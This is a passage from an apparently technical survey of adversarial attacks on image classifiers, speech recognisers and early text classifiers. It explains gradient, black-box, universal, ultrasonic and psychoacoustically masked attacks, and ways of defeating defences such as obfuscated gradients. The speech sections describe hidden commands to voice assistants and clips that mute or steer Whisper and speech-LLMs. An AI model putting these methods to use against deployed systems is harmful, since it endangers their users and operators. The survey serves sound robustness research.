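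They also built versions for the other two norms. The L0 version starts by allowing changes to every pixel, then repeatedly freezes the pixel that contributes least, until the attack can no longer succeed. With randomly chosen targets on MNIST, it changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 45 for the better of two versions of Papernot and colleagues' attack. On ImageNet, the L-infinity version always reached a randomly chosen target, and could do so by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel. The fast gradient sign method reached the target 2% of the time.

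All three attacks succeeded every time against defensively distilled networks. The average L2 distortion rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, so distillation made attacks slightly harder but did not remove the adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner pointed out that an attack can only give an upper bound on a network's robustness. A failed attack may mean that the network is robust or that the attack is poor.

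### Attacking a model through its labels

Jacobians and logits are available only to someone who has the model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used a four-step method to attack classifiers that companies hosted online and that returned only a label.

1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind and ask the target to label them.
2. Train a substitute network on these inputs and labels.
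3. Create new inputs where the substitute's output changes fastest, ask the target to label those too, and train again.
4. After several rounds, make adversarial examples against the substitute and send them to the target.

In the third step, each existing input *x* produces one new input,

*x* + *λ* · sign(*J*),

where *J* is the list of rates at which the substitute's output for the target's label changes with each pixel, and *λ* is the step size, usually 0.1. The aim is to learn where the target switches from one label to another with as few queries as possible. Inputs made from random noise did not work, probably because they looked nothing like real digits.

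The researchers had a company called MetaMind train a digit classifier on MNIST through its online service, which did not reveal the network's design. They drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and doubled the set six times, to 6,400. The substitute model they trained on these digits labelled only 67% of MNIST test digits correctly, but MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 78.7% of the adversarial examples made with it. When the researchers started with 150 MNIST test images instead, MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.2%. They then attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using simple linear models as substitutes. Amazon's classifier mislabelled 96.2% of the adversarial examples, and Google's mislabelled 88.9%.

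These rates depend on large perturbations. The MetaMind figures are for fast gradient sign examples with *ε* at 0.3, almost a third of the range from black to white. Against a network the researchers trained themselves, 22% of examples transferred with *ε* at 0.25 and 85% with *ε* at 0.5. Still, the attack needed no gradient from the target, so a defence that only hid the gradient did not stop it.

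### One perturbation for every image

All these attacks compute a separate perturbation for each input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation *v* that works on most images. It has to meet two conditions:

|*v*| ≤ *ξ*, and the probability that *x* + *v* gets a different label from *x* is at least 1 − *δ*.

Here *ξ* is the budget, and *δ* is the share of images that the attacker is willing to miss. The algorithm starts with *v* at zero and goes through a set of training images. If *v* already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on. If not, it finds the smallest addition that would change the label, adds it to *v*, and trims *v* to fit the budget. It goes through the set repeatedly until *v* changes the labels of enough images.

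Perturbations computed from 10,000 training images and limited to 10 grey levels per pixel changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of new ImageNet photographs, depending on which of six networks they targeted. A perturbation computed from only 500 training images, fewer than the number of ImageNet classes, still changed GoogLeNet's labels on more than 30% of new photographs. The perturbations also transferred between networks, and one made for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of labels on each of the other five. These figures count all changed labels, including some on images that the network had already misclassified.

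The networks assigned most of the altered images to a few classes, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call dominant labels. They suspect that these classes occupy large regions of the space of possible images, so that moving in one direction reaches them from almost any image. Further training on images with universal perturbations helped only a little. For one network, a newly computed perturbation still changed 76.2% of labels, down from 93.7% before the training. An attacker needs the model only once, to compute such a perturbation, and can then add it to any number of images. Researchers later looked for the equivalent in text, a fixed string of tokens that causes errors in many different inputs.

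### Projected gradient descent and min-max training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single formula:

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ].

*S* is the set of permitted perturbations, such as all those that change no pixel by more than *ε*. The inner part is the attack, which searches for the perturbation that raises the loss *L* the most. The outer part is the training, which adjusts the parameters *θ* to minimize that worst loss. If the worst loss were small for every image, no permitted perturbation could fool the network.

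Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign step with a smaller step size *α*:

next *x* = Π(*x* + *α* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*))).

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves any pixel that has passed the limit back to the limit. For example, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel with an original value of 100 goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stays at 108, if the gradient stays positive. If the gradient changes sign, the pixel's value moves back down, which cannot happen in a single large step. The attack starts from a random point within the budget, and the attacker can run it many times and keep the best result. Biggio and colleagues' 2013 attack on digits and PDF files had already combined gradient steps with projection into the permitted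 range.

A search like this can get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even though the loss is higher somewhere else. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart but reached very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, and that a network trained against PGD would also resist other attacks of that kind.

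The training procedure replaces each training image with its PGD version and then updates the parameters as usual. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on a mixture of original images and one-step adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues found that at large budgets, training on one-step examples gave no protection against PGD, because the network overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that the one-step method produces. Network size also mattered, since small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class.

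The table gives the accuracy of their networks under increasingly strong white-box attacks.

| Attack | MNIST, *ε* = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, *ε* = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, one run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| Strongest PGD | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 starts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

With ordinary training, the same CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of ordinary images correctly, so adversarial training lowered its accuracy on them by about eight percentage points. Testing the adversarially trained network with only the one-step attack would have overstated its robustness by ten points. Mądry and colleagues published their code and invited others to attack the networks.

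### Reporting the worst result within a budget

By 2018 researchers commonly reported robustness by fixing a norm and a budget, attacking every test image within that budget, and giving the share that the model still labeled correctly under their strongest attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses this example of such a claim: 90% accuracy when no pixel changes by more than 0.031 and the attacker has full white-box access. Anyone can test this claim, and a single attack that lowers accuracy below 90% under those conditions refutes it.

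The perturbation budget, *ε*, has to be small enough that the image's original label is still correct. Mądry and colleagues criticise an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at an *ε* of 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel by half its range can turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier could score that well against the best possible attack. The reported accuracy showed only that the attack used in the paper had missed this easy solution.

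When researchers run several attacks, an image should count as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. If one attack fools the model on images 1 to 4 out of ten and another fools it on images 4 to 7, accuracy is 60% under each attack alone. An attacker who tries both fools the model on seven images, which leaves an accuracy of 30%.

A fixed list of attacks is still not enough to test a defence, as Athalye and colleagues showed with nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. Seven of them relied on depriving attackers of a useful gradient without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues call this "obfuscated gradients" and distinguish three ways it happens, each with its own remedy.

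- **Shattered gradients.** The defence includes a step with no usable slope, such as compressing the image. The attacker runs the real step when computing the output, but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the step returns nearly the same image, simply leaving it out of the gradient calculation works.
- **Random gradients.** The defence changes the image or the network at random, so one gradient says little about the next run. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
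- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** The defence runs a long chain of computations, through which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables, or uses an approximation as before.

The table shows four of the defences, which their inventors tested on different datasets and budgets.

| Defence | Accuracy its inventors reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
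|---|---|---|
| Coding each pixel as a row of zeros and ones, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Compressing, cropping or rebuilding the image | over 60% | 0% |
| Resizing and padding the image at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| Moving the image towards one that a generative model finds more probable | 46% | 9% |

The first defence, thermometer encoding, turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. A small change in the pixel usually leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is zero, the same obstacle that one-hot vectors create in text. In the defence's own tests, adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. An attacker with full knowledge can do anything that a less informed one can, so the higher accuracy under the white-box attack must have reflected a flaw in that attack rather than robustness. Under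 the new attack, thermometer encoding with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone, which kept roughly 50% accuracy.

Athalye and colleagues list other signs that a defence is obfuscating gradients. A one-step attack may beat an iterative one, random guessing may find adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks missed, or an attack with no limit on the perturbation may fail to reach 100% success. Their new attacks completely defeated six of the seven defences that obfuscated gradients and partly defeated the seventh. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not obfuscate gradients, held up as claimed, with 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

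They concluded that inventors should test a defence with an adaptive attack, one designed after the defence is complete by someone who knows exactly how it works. Artificially limiting the attacker's computing time also makes no sense, since making each attack ten times slower does not make the model any more robust.

### Image robustness today

Designing a new attack for every defence takes skill, and results from different attacks are hard to compare. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD, a third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, queries the model instead of using its gradients. An image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail. The public leaderboard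 RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. AutoAttack does not adapt to each defence, so RobustBench also restricts entries to keep out models that merely make gradients useless.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 robust models on RobustBench with ordinary models. The table gives average accuracies, and the best ordinary model's accuracy on unaltered images.

| Dataset and budget | Robust models, unaltered images | Robust models, under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
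|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% |

The leading model on CIFAR-10 with the L-infinity budget, MeanSparse, gets 75.28% of images right under attack and 93.6% without one. Mądry and colleagues' network got 45.8% in 2017 under a weaker attack, so accuracy under attack has risen by about 30 points. But the newest entries in this category date from 2024, and a quarter of the images still have a perturbation that fools the best model. Robust models are also still less accurate than ordinary models on unaltered images. Some of the gap in the table comes from robust models using older designs, but when Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the robust models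 were still 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate on average.

Larger models and more data are unlikely to close the gap soon. For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted curves to predict accuracy from model size, amount of data and image quality. They then used the curves to plan a larger training run on 300 million images, which produced a model with 74% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. But the curves level off near 90%, and reaching that accuracy with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

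Bartoldson and colleagues also showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model. From this small test, they estimated that people would also score about 90% on the benchmark, because around a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels. People could not agree, for example, that one picture labelled "horse" still showed a horse. The assumption that a small perturbation leaves the true label unchanged therefore fails for some images even at the standard budget of 8/255, and a model could score 100% only by giving some labels that people would reject.

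## Speech recognition, from 2016

Speech recognisers were harder to attack than image classifiers for two reasons. An image classifier takes in nearly raw pixels and returns one label, while a speech recogniser first reduces the sound wave to a compact description of its frequencies and then returns a whole sentence. It took until 2018 for researchers to alter a recording so that it still sounded much like the original but a neural speech recogniser transcribed it as any sentence they chose.

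### Commands that people cannot understand or hear

Some early attacks on voice assistants played spoken commands that anyone nearby could understand. Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, then made commands that phones acted on but people often heard as noise. Most recognisers cut sound into frames of about 20 milliseconds and reduce each frame to a few numbers, called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which describe its dominant frequencies. This step discards details that help people understand speech. In a black-box attack, the researchers converted a spoken command into MFCCs and back into sound, added noise, and kept the result if the phone still recognised the command and they could not.

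Phones recognised the garbled "OK Google" 95% of the time, while paid online listeners understood it 22% of the time. But listeners understood the garbled "Call 911" 94% of the time, more often than the normal recording (87%). The researchers had misjudged how clear it was, and Americans may also recognise the phrase easily.

Their white-box attack on CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, worked better. It gave each speech sound about four frames instead of the usual dozen, because Sphinx is much less sensitive than people to how long a sound lasts. When one of these commands was played through a loudspeaker, Sphinx recognised it in 82 of 100 tries. Listeners wrote 377 transcriptions of the commands, and only one had the right meaning.

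Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, made commands completely inaudible by moving them to ultrasound, above 20 kHz. They relied on a flaw in microphones, whose output includes a small term proportional to the square of the input. If *m* is the command and cos(2π*ft*) an ultrasonic tone, the attacker plays

(1 + *m*) · cos(2π*ft*).

The square of this is ½(1 + *m*)² · (1 + cos(4π*ft*)), which contains *m* at its original, audible frequencies. The device then filters out the remaining ultrasound and passes the command to the recogniser. The researchers tested the attack on 16 devices running seven recognition systems. Among other things, they got Siri to start a FaceTime call.

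Neither attack produces adversarial examples in the usual sense. Both create a new sound, so there is no original transcript that should stay the same. In the ultrasound attack, the recogniser transcribes the command correctly, and the fault is in the microphone.

### Wrong words, but not chosen ones

Word error rate, the usual measure of a recogniser's mistakes, is the number of words it substitutes, omits or inserts, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. This rate changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. In *Houdini*, Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) replaced it with a smooth loss, the error rate of the current transcript multiplied by a probability that approaches 1 as the network scores that transcript further above the correct one. At the smallest perturbation they tried, attacks using this loss caused a word error rate 2.3 times as high as attacks using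 the recogniser's training loss did.

About 100 people took a listening test known as ABX. They heard an original clip and its altered version, then a third clip, and had to say which of the two it matched. They chose correctly 53.73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers had made the altered clips to fool a different network, but Google Voice also produced garbled transcripts when they played the clips to an Android phone.

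Targeted attacks were less successful. One attack aimed for "a green thank saint frenzier", which resembles the original "a great saint saint Francis Xavier", but produced "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". When the target sounded very different from the original, the network's mistakes had little to do with the target. Cisse and colleagues concluded that targeted attacks "seem to be much more challenging" on speech recognisers than on the vision systems they had also attacked.

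### A loss for a whole sentence

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) overcame this limit with a white-box attack on Mozilla's open-source version of DeepSpeech, a neural speech recogniser. An attacker can directly raise the score that an image classifier gives to one label, but a speech recogniser cannot compute a score for every possible sentence. DeepSpeech divides each second of sound into 50 frames. For each frame, it computes the probability of each letter, the space and a special blank. Software then merges repeated characters and deletes the blanks. If "–" is the blank, the frames *a a b – – b* become "abb".

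Many sequences of frames therefore spell the same text. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) adds up the probabilities of all these sequences. Suppose a clip has two frames, each with a probability of 0.6 for *a*, 0.3 for the blank and 0.1 for *b*. Three sequences spell "a": *a a* (0.36), *a –* (0.18) and *– a* (0.18). Their total is 0.72, and the CTC loss is its negative logarithm, 0.33. An attacker can lower this loss for a chosen sentence without deciding in advance which frame should hold which letter.

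The MFCC step was the other obstacle, because an attacker who works out how to change a sound's MFCCs still needs a sound that produces the changed values. Carlini and Wagner treated the step as another layer of the network and used the chain rule to compute the gradient with respect to every audio sample. They also optimised the whole recording at once, whereas the white-box attack on Sphinx had built its commands frame by frame.

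They measured a perturbation *δ* by comparing its largest sample with the largest sample of the recording *x*, in decibels:

dB = 20 · log₁₀(max|*δ*| / max|*x*|).

This is an L-infinity norm on a logarithmic scale. At −20 dB the perturbation peaks at a tenth of the recording's peak amplitude, and at −40 dB it peaks at a hundredth. For a target sentence *t*, the attack solves

minimise |*δ*|² + *c* · CTC-loss(*x* + *δ*, *t*), with *δ* no louder than a limit *τ*.

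Each time the attack finds a solution, it lowers *τ* and searches again, stopping when it finds none. Minimising the loudest sample directly would often have made the search oscillate instead of converging.

Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings and tried to turn each into ten randomly chosen wrong sentences. DeepSpeech transcribed all 1,000 results exactly as intended. The average distortion was −31 dB, meaning its peak amplitude was 2.8% of the recording's. They compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. In 95% of cases, the distortion was between −45 and −15 dB, or 0.6% to 18%. Each extra character in the target sentence added about 0.1 dB.

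They then reduced the distortion in a second step. If the target is "ABCD" and DeepSpeech already writes "ABCX", only the last letter has to change. But making the "A" more certain also lowers the CTC loss, so the attack keeps altering that part of the sound too. Their image attack had avoided this waste with a loss that stops falling once the target is ahead, and they applied the same idea to each frame:

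frame loss = max(highest score of any other character − score of the target character, 0).

This requires a target character for every frame. Carlini and Wagner took these characters from the result of the first step, kept them fixed, and continued the search from there with the new loss. They also gave each frame its own weight *c*, because a single weight large enough for the hardest character would distort the easier ones more than necessary. The table shows the average distortion for this and other tasks.

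| Task | Distortion | Peak amplitude relative to the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to a chosen sentence, first step | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Speech to a chosen sentence, after the second step | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Speech to text at 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 12.6% |
| Classical music to a chosen sentence | −20 dB | 10% |
| Speech to an empty transcript | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

The second step's examples work reliably only if the software picks the most probable character in each frame. Against beam search, which compares many sequences before choosing a transcript, the resulting transcript was often close to the target but not exact.

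The examples were also fragile. A little random noise undid them, and making them withstand it took about 10 dB more distortion, which roughly triples the amplitude. Making them survive MP3 compression took about 15 dB more. None of them worked when a loudspeaker played them to a microphone.

### Why one gradient step fails

The fast gradient sign method, which had worked well on images, could not make a speech recogniser output a chosen sentence. Carlini and Wagner compared the CTC loss along two straight lines from a recording, one in the direction of the gradient's signs and one towards a known adversarial example. The loss fell faster at first along the gradient-sign line, but levelled off far too high to produce the target. Along the line towards the adversarial example, it fell slowly at first but eventually became low enough. They attribute the loss's curvature to the MFCC calculation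 and to DeepSpeech's recurrent layers, which process the frames in order and pass information from each to the next.

DeepSpeech is far from linear over the distance a targeted attack has to cover, yet the iterative attack succeeded every time. This counts against Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation as a full account of adversarial examples.

Some of the difference between speech and images comes from the attacker's goal rather than the kind of input. The one-step method did cause untargeted errors in DeepSpeech, and even on photographs it had rarely produced a chosen label. Producing a chosen sentence is harder still, because many frames have to produce the right character at once.

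### A search without gradients

Also in January 2018, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, in *Did you hear that?*, attacked a speech classifier without using gradients. Carlini and Wagner's attack showed that a gradient could be computed efficiently through the MFCC step, which Alzantot et al. had believed impossible. But the method of Alzantot et al. had the advantage of being black-box, needing only the classifier's output probabilities.

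It uses a genetic algorithm. The attacker makes a set of copies of a clip and adds random noise to some of the samples in each copy. The algorithm then repeats three operations:

1. Selection picks pairs of copies, favouring those to which the classifier gives a high probability for the target word.
2. Crossover mixes the samples of each pair to make a new copy.
3. Mutation occasionally adds more random noise to the new copy.

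The noise affects only the eight lowest bits of each 16-bit sample, so it changes a sample by at most 255 units, or 0.8% of the largest possible value. The same group soon used a similar genetic algorithm to attack text classifiers by replacing words instead of adding noise.

The classifier only had to recognise single words such as "yes", "no" and "stop" in one-second clips, a much simpler task than transcription. With a limit of 500 rounds, the attack succeeded in 87% of 4,500 attempts to turn one word into another and took a median of 37 seconds per clip.

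Twenty-three people then labelled 1,500 of the successful clips. They gave the original word for 89% of them, the attacker's target for 0.6%, and something else for 9.4%. Alzantot and colleagues report no figure for unaltered clips, so some of these errors may be ordinary mishearing. The results show that the right answer usually stayed the same. Unlike the *Houdini* experiment, this one did not test whether listeners noticed the added noise. Alzantot and colleagues expected them to hear it as background noise.

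### Hiding noise beneath speech

Noise with a low peak amplitude can still be audible. Carlini and Wagner's attack spreads its perturbation evenly over a recording, including quiet moments when little else covers it. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) instead places the perturbation where the speech drowns it out. The method relies on frequency masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible.

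Their method splits the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, about an eighth of a second each, and computes the power at every frequency. It finds the strong peaks, estimates how much each one hides its neighbours, and combines these effects with the quietest level that people can hear in silence. The result is a threshold *θ*(*k*) for each frequency *k*. If *p*(*k*) is the perturbation's power at that frequency, the audibility loss is

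the average over *k* of max(*p*(*k*) − *θ*(*k*), 0).

For example, if the threshold is 40 dB, a perturbation at 35 dB adds nothing to the loss, and one at 46 dB adds 6 before averaging.

The attack first finds a perturbation with a small peak that produces the target sentence. It then drops the limit on the peak and minimises the audibility loss together with the recogniser's loss. It increases the weight on the audibility loss whenever the perturbation still produces the target, and reduces that weight when the perturbation keeps failing. The final perturbation can therefore have a higher peak than the first but be harder to hear.

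All 1,000 attacks on Lingvo, a recogniser with a newer design than DeepSpeech, produced the exact target sentence. Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake. Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online to compare their examples with those from the earlier attack.

| Recording | Listeners who heard noise in a single clip | Listeners who judged it identical to the original |
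|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 19% | 85% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 66% | 24% |
| Qin and colleagues' attack | 23% | 76% |

The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. But when people heard the original and the masked version together and had to pick the more natural one, they chose the original 66% of the time. A listener who has only the altered clip is thus very unlikely to notice anything. A direct comparison can still reveal the change, but an attacker would rarely give a victim the original.

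Qin and colleagues also wanted their examples to work when played in a room. They simulated rooms with different sizes and echoes and searched for perturbations that worked in many of them, including rooms not used in the search. Neither Carlini and Wagner's examples nor Qin and colleagues' own masked ones ever worked in these simulations. Louder perturbations designed for simulated rooms worked about 63% of the time, and 50% after masking. But people heard noise in 83% of those masked clips, compared with 6% of unaltered ones. Qin and colleagues did not get any of their examples to work through a real loudspeaker. They cite other researchers whose examples did, but only with phrases of two or three words and often with louder noise.

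Masking has since become a standard limit on how much an attack may change a sound. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) uses it with projected gradient descent, reducing any added noise that exceeds the masking threshold after each step. This attack made four leading programs for removing background noise from speech produce unintelligible output. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) combines a masking penalty with playback from a portable speaker to a laptop's microphone.

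### Whisper and newer attacks

In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a recogniser trained on about 680,000 hours of speech. It works well in ordinary noise, but Olivier and Raj (2022) found in *There is more than one kind of robustness* that it was still vulnerable to attackers. The table gives word error rates for two sizes of Whisper and for a recogniser from the SpeechBrain toolkit trained on far less speech.

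| Model | No noise | White noise as strong as the speech | Adversarial noise 35 dB weaker than the speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 2.4% | 89.1% | 75.9% |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 75.4% |
| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 45.3% |

The adversarial noise had about a three-thousandth of the energy of the white noise but caused both Whisper models to make more errors. Whisper small handled white noise much better than SpeechBrain's model but did just as badly under attack. Olivier and Raj also ran a targeted attack on 17 recordings, which made the Whisper models write "OK Google, browse to evil.com" in 53% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

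Randomised smoothing is a defence that adds random noise to a recording before transcription. Under a somewhat weaker attack, it cut the error rate of one Whisper model from 80.4% to 21.4%. But it raised the error rate on ordinary speech from 3.4% to 9.6%, a trade-off already known from image models.

Carlini and Wagner had found that silence was the easiest target, and Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, turned this into a universal attack. Whisper ends each transcript with a special marker that corresponds to no real sound. The attack adds a 0.64-second clip before the speech to make Whisper produce this marker immediately. Finding the clip requires the model's gradients, but the finished clip works on recordings the attacker has never heard. For each of eight Whisper models, a clip made for that model produced empty transcripts for more than 97% of new recordings. Most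 failures were on long recordings. The attack doesn't change the speech itself, and the clip probably sounds like a short burst of quiet static.

Similar clips can control language models that accept speech. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) describes one meant to mute only recordings of female speakers. It muted 92.2% of them, and 85.4% when the researchers limited the clip's loudness.

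Some defences work against these clips. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) proposes a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, tested this defence and adversarial training on Whisper small. The muting attack caused a word error rate of 99.5% on the undefended model, 7.5% with a low-pass filter, and 6.1% after adversarial training. Adversarial training also reduced the word error rate under a standard projected gradient descent attack from 61.1% to 8.7%.

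Their own attack still caused 71.3% after that training. It converts speech into features learned by another network, changes those features by at most 10% of their overall size, and uses a speech generator to turn them back into sound. The defences had prepared Whisper for noise added to a waveform, and this attack adds none. But limiting the change in features does not by itself guarantee that a person still hears the same words. Liao and colleagues also created all the adversarial audio using the undefended model, then tested it on the defended ones. An attacker who targets a defended model directly may do better, as Athalye and colleagues had argued for images, so the low figures for the older attacks may overstate the defended models' robustness.

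An attacker targeting live speech also does not know which words will come next. The system in *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) transcribes the first seconds of a sentence, uses the language model Llama 3 to guess the continuation, and generates three seconds of matching noise in an average of 0.6 seconds. At its strongest setting, it raised the word error rate of the recogniser Wav2Vec 2.0 from 2% to 35.6%, about three times what the best earlier real-time attack achieved. The noise was 20 dB weaker than the speech, but much stronger than the noise Olivier and Raj used. With no delay, the attack also beat projected gradient descent working from the complete recording. An attacker with the complete recording could have used the same noise, so this result is better evidence that the gradient search was weak than that guessing is valuable.

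### Audibility, and what text lacks

Xie and colleagues also note that the norms used for images are a poor measure of what people hear. An L-infinity limit treats a faint hiss during a pause the same as one beneath a loud vowel, though only the first is likely to be audible. Qin and colleagues could correct this because research on hearing had already shown which sounds hide others. They turned that knowledge into a loss that they could minimise by gradient descent, then checked the result with listeners.

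Researchers working on text had no such threshold to use. A reader can see every changed letter, and a long or striking word does not hide a misspelling in the next one. They therefore had to ask whether a reader would understand the altered sentence in the same way and accept it as normal writing, which is harder to calculate than loudness. The method for computing the perturbation also had to change. In speech, the MFCC step is ordinary arithmetic, so a gradient can pass through it to the sound samples, and an attacker can change each sample slightly. In text, the gradient reaches the embeddings, but the attacker still has to choose whole tokens.

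## The first attacks on text, 2016 to 2017, and why text is different

In April 2016, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, who had recently fooled a digit classifier by brightening chosen pixels, tried the same idea on sentences. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* describes their attack on a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The attack changed the label of all 2,000 reviews they tried it on, but the altered review they print as an example doesn't read naturally. It begins "Excellent wouldn't rent this one".

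### A Jacobian attack on film reviews

The network was a long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network with a memory cell that helps it keep or discard information as it reads. A basic recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates a state *h* after each:

*h*ₜ = tanh(*w* · *h*ₜ₋₁ + *v* · *x*ₜ + *b*).

Here *x*ₜ is the embedding of word number *t*, and *w*, *v* and *b* are parameters that the network reuses for every word. The state feeds back into itself, and the chain rule for computing gradients does not apply directly to such a loop. Papernot and colleagues therefore unfolded the network into a chain of identical copies, one for each word, so a 71-word review gives a chain of 71 copies. The attacker can then compute the Jacobian back through the chain to every word's embedding.

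The network's dictionary held 10,000 common words, each with an embedding of 128 numbers. The attack repeats four steps until the label changes:

1. Pick a word in the review.
2. Compute how the score of the current label changes with each of the 128 numbers in that word's embedding, and keep only the signs.
3. Compare every dictionary word with the original, number by number, and choose the one whose differences best match the direction that lowers the score.
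4. Put the chosen word into the review and run the network again.

Suppose embeddings had only three numbers, the original word was at (0.2, −0.5, 0.7), and the score rose with the first and third numbers and fell with the second. To lower the score, the attacker would want a word with a lower first number, a higher second and a lower third. A word at (0.1, 0.3, −0.2) meets all three conditions, and a word at (0.1, 0.3, 0.9) meets two. With 128 numbers, there are 2¹²⁸ possible patterns of increases and decreases, and the dictionary contains at most 10,000 of them. If the patterns were random, even the best word would match only about 85 of the 128 desired changes. The rule also ignores how far the new word is from the old one, so their meanings may be very different.

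The attack replaced an average of 9.18 words per review, about 13% of the average length of 71.06 words. The same group's attack on digits had changed about 4% of the pixels. The example in the paper turns "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" into "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". A person would still call the review negative, but would also notice that something was wrong with it.

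The 100% success rate was measured on reviews that the network had trained on and classified without error. On 500 new reviews its accuracy was 78.21%, and Papernot and colleagues give no attack results for those. They did not test the altered reviews on readers, and they left grammar to future work. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues later compared several kinds of attack on text in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021). People rated the examples made without any constraint on meaning or grammar as poor quality.

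In a second experiment in the 2016 paper, Papernot and colleagues trained a simple recurrent network to turn one sequence of numbers into another, each ten steps long. In the example they show, large changes to two input values altered two output values they had chosen. The inputs could take any value, so the attack didn't have to pick replacements from a dictionary. The network's recurrent loop had therefore been easy to deal with, and the difficulty of attacking the film reviews came from the words.

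### Four obstacles, worked through on one sentence

The sentence about dollar rental night has ten words, so the network receives 1,280 numbers. A step of the fast gradient sign method produces ten new points in embedding space, and generally none of them matches a word. The attacker can replace each point with the nearest word, but after a small step that is usually the original word, which undoes the attack. A larger step may reach another word, but the gradient may no longer be reliable at that distance. An image attacker also has to round, but only to the nearest of 256 brightness levels. A defender can still use the points between words, because training on perturbed embeddings doesn't require converting them back into text.

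*Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) applied the fast gradient sign method to text without addressing this obstacle. The target was a classifier that reads each character as a one-hot vector and sorts encyclopaedia entries into 14 classes. The attack moved an entry about a Suzuki motorcycle from "Means of Transportation" to "Company", but it also turned "dual purpose motorcycle" into "dualepurposecmotorcycle" and made the rest just as hard to read. Changing only the characters with the largest gradients still produced "purboce matorcycle".

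Another obstacle is that a sentence has few words to change. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation, an image attack succeeds because more than 100,000 tiny changes all push the classifier's score in the same direction. An attacker who may replace *r* words can move a linear classifier's score by at most *r* times the largest effect of any single replacement. A ten-word sentence allows few replacements, so each one must have a large effect. The words with the largest effects, such as "excellent" in a film review, tend to be the ones that a reader also takes as evidence about the film.

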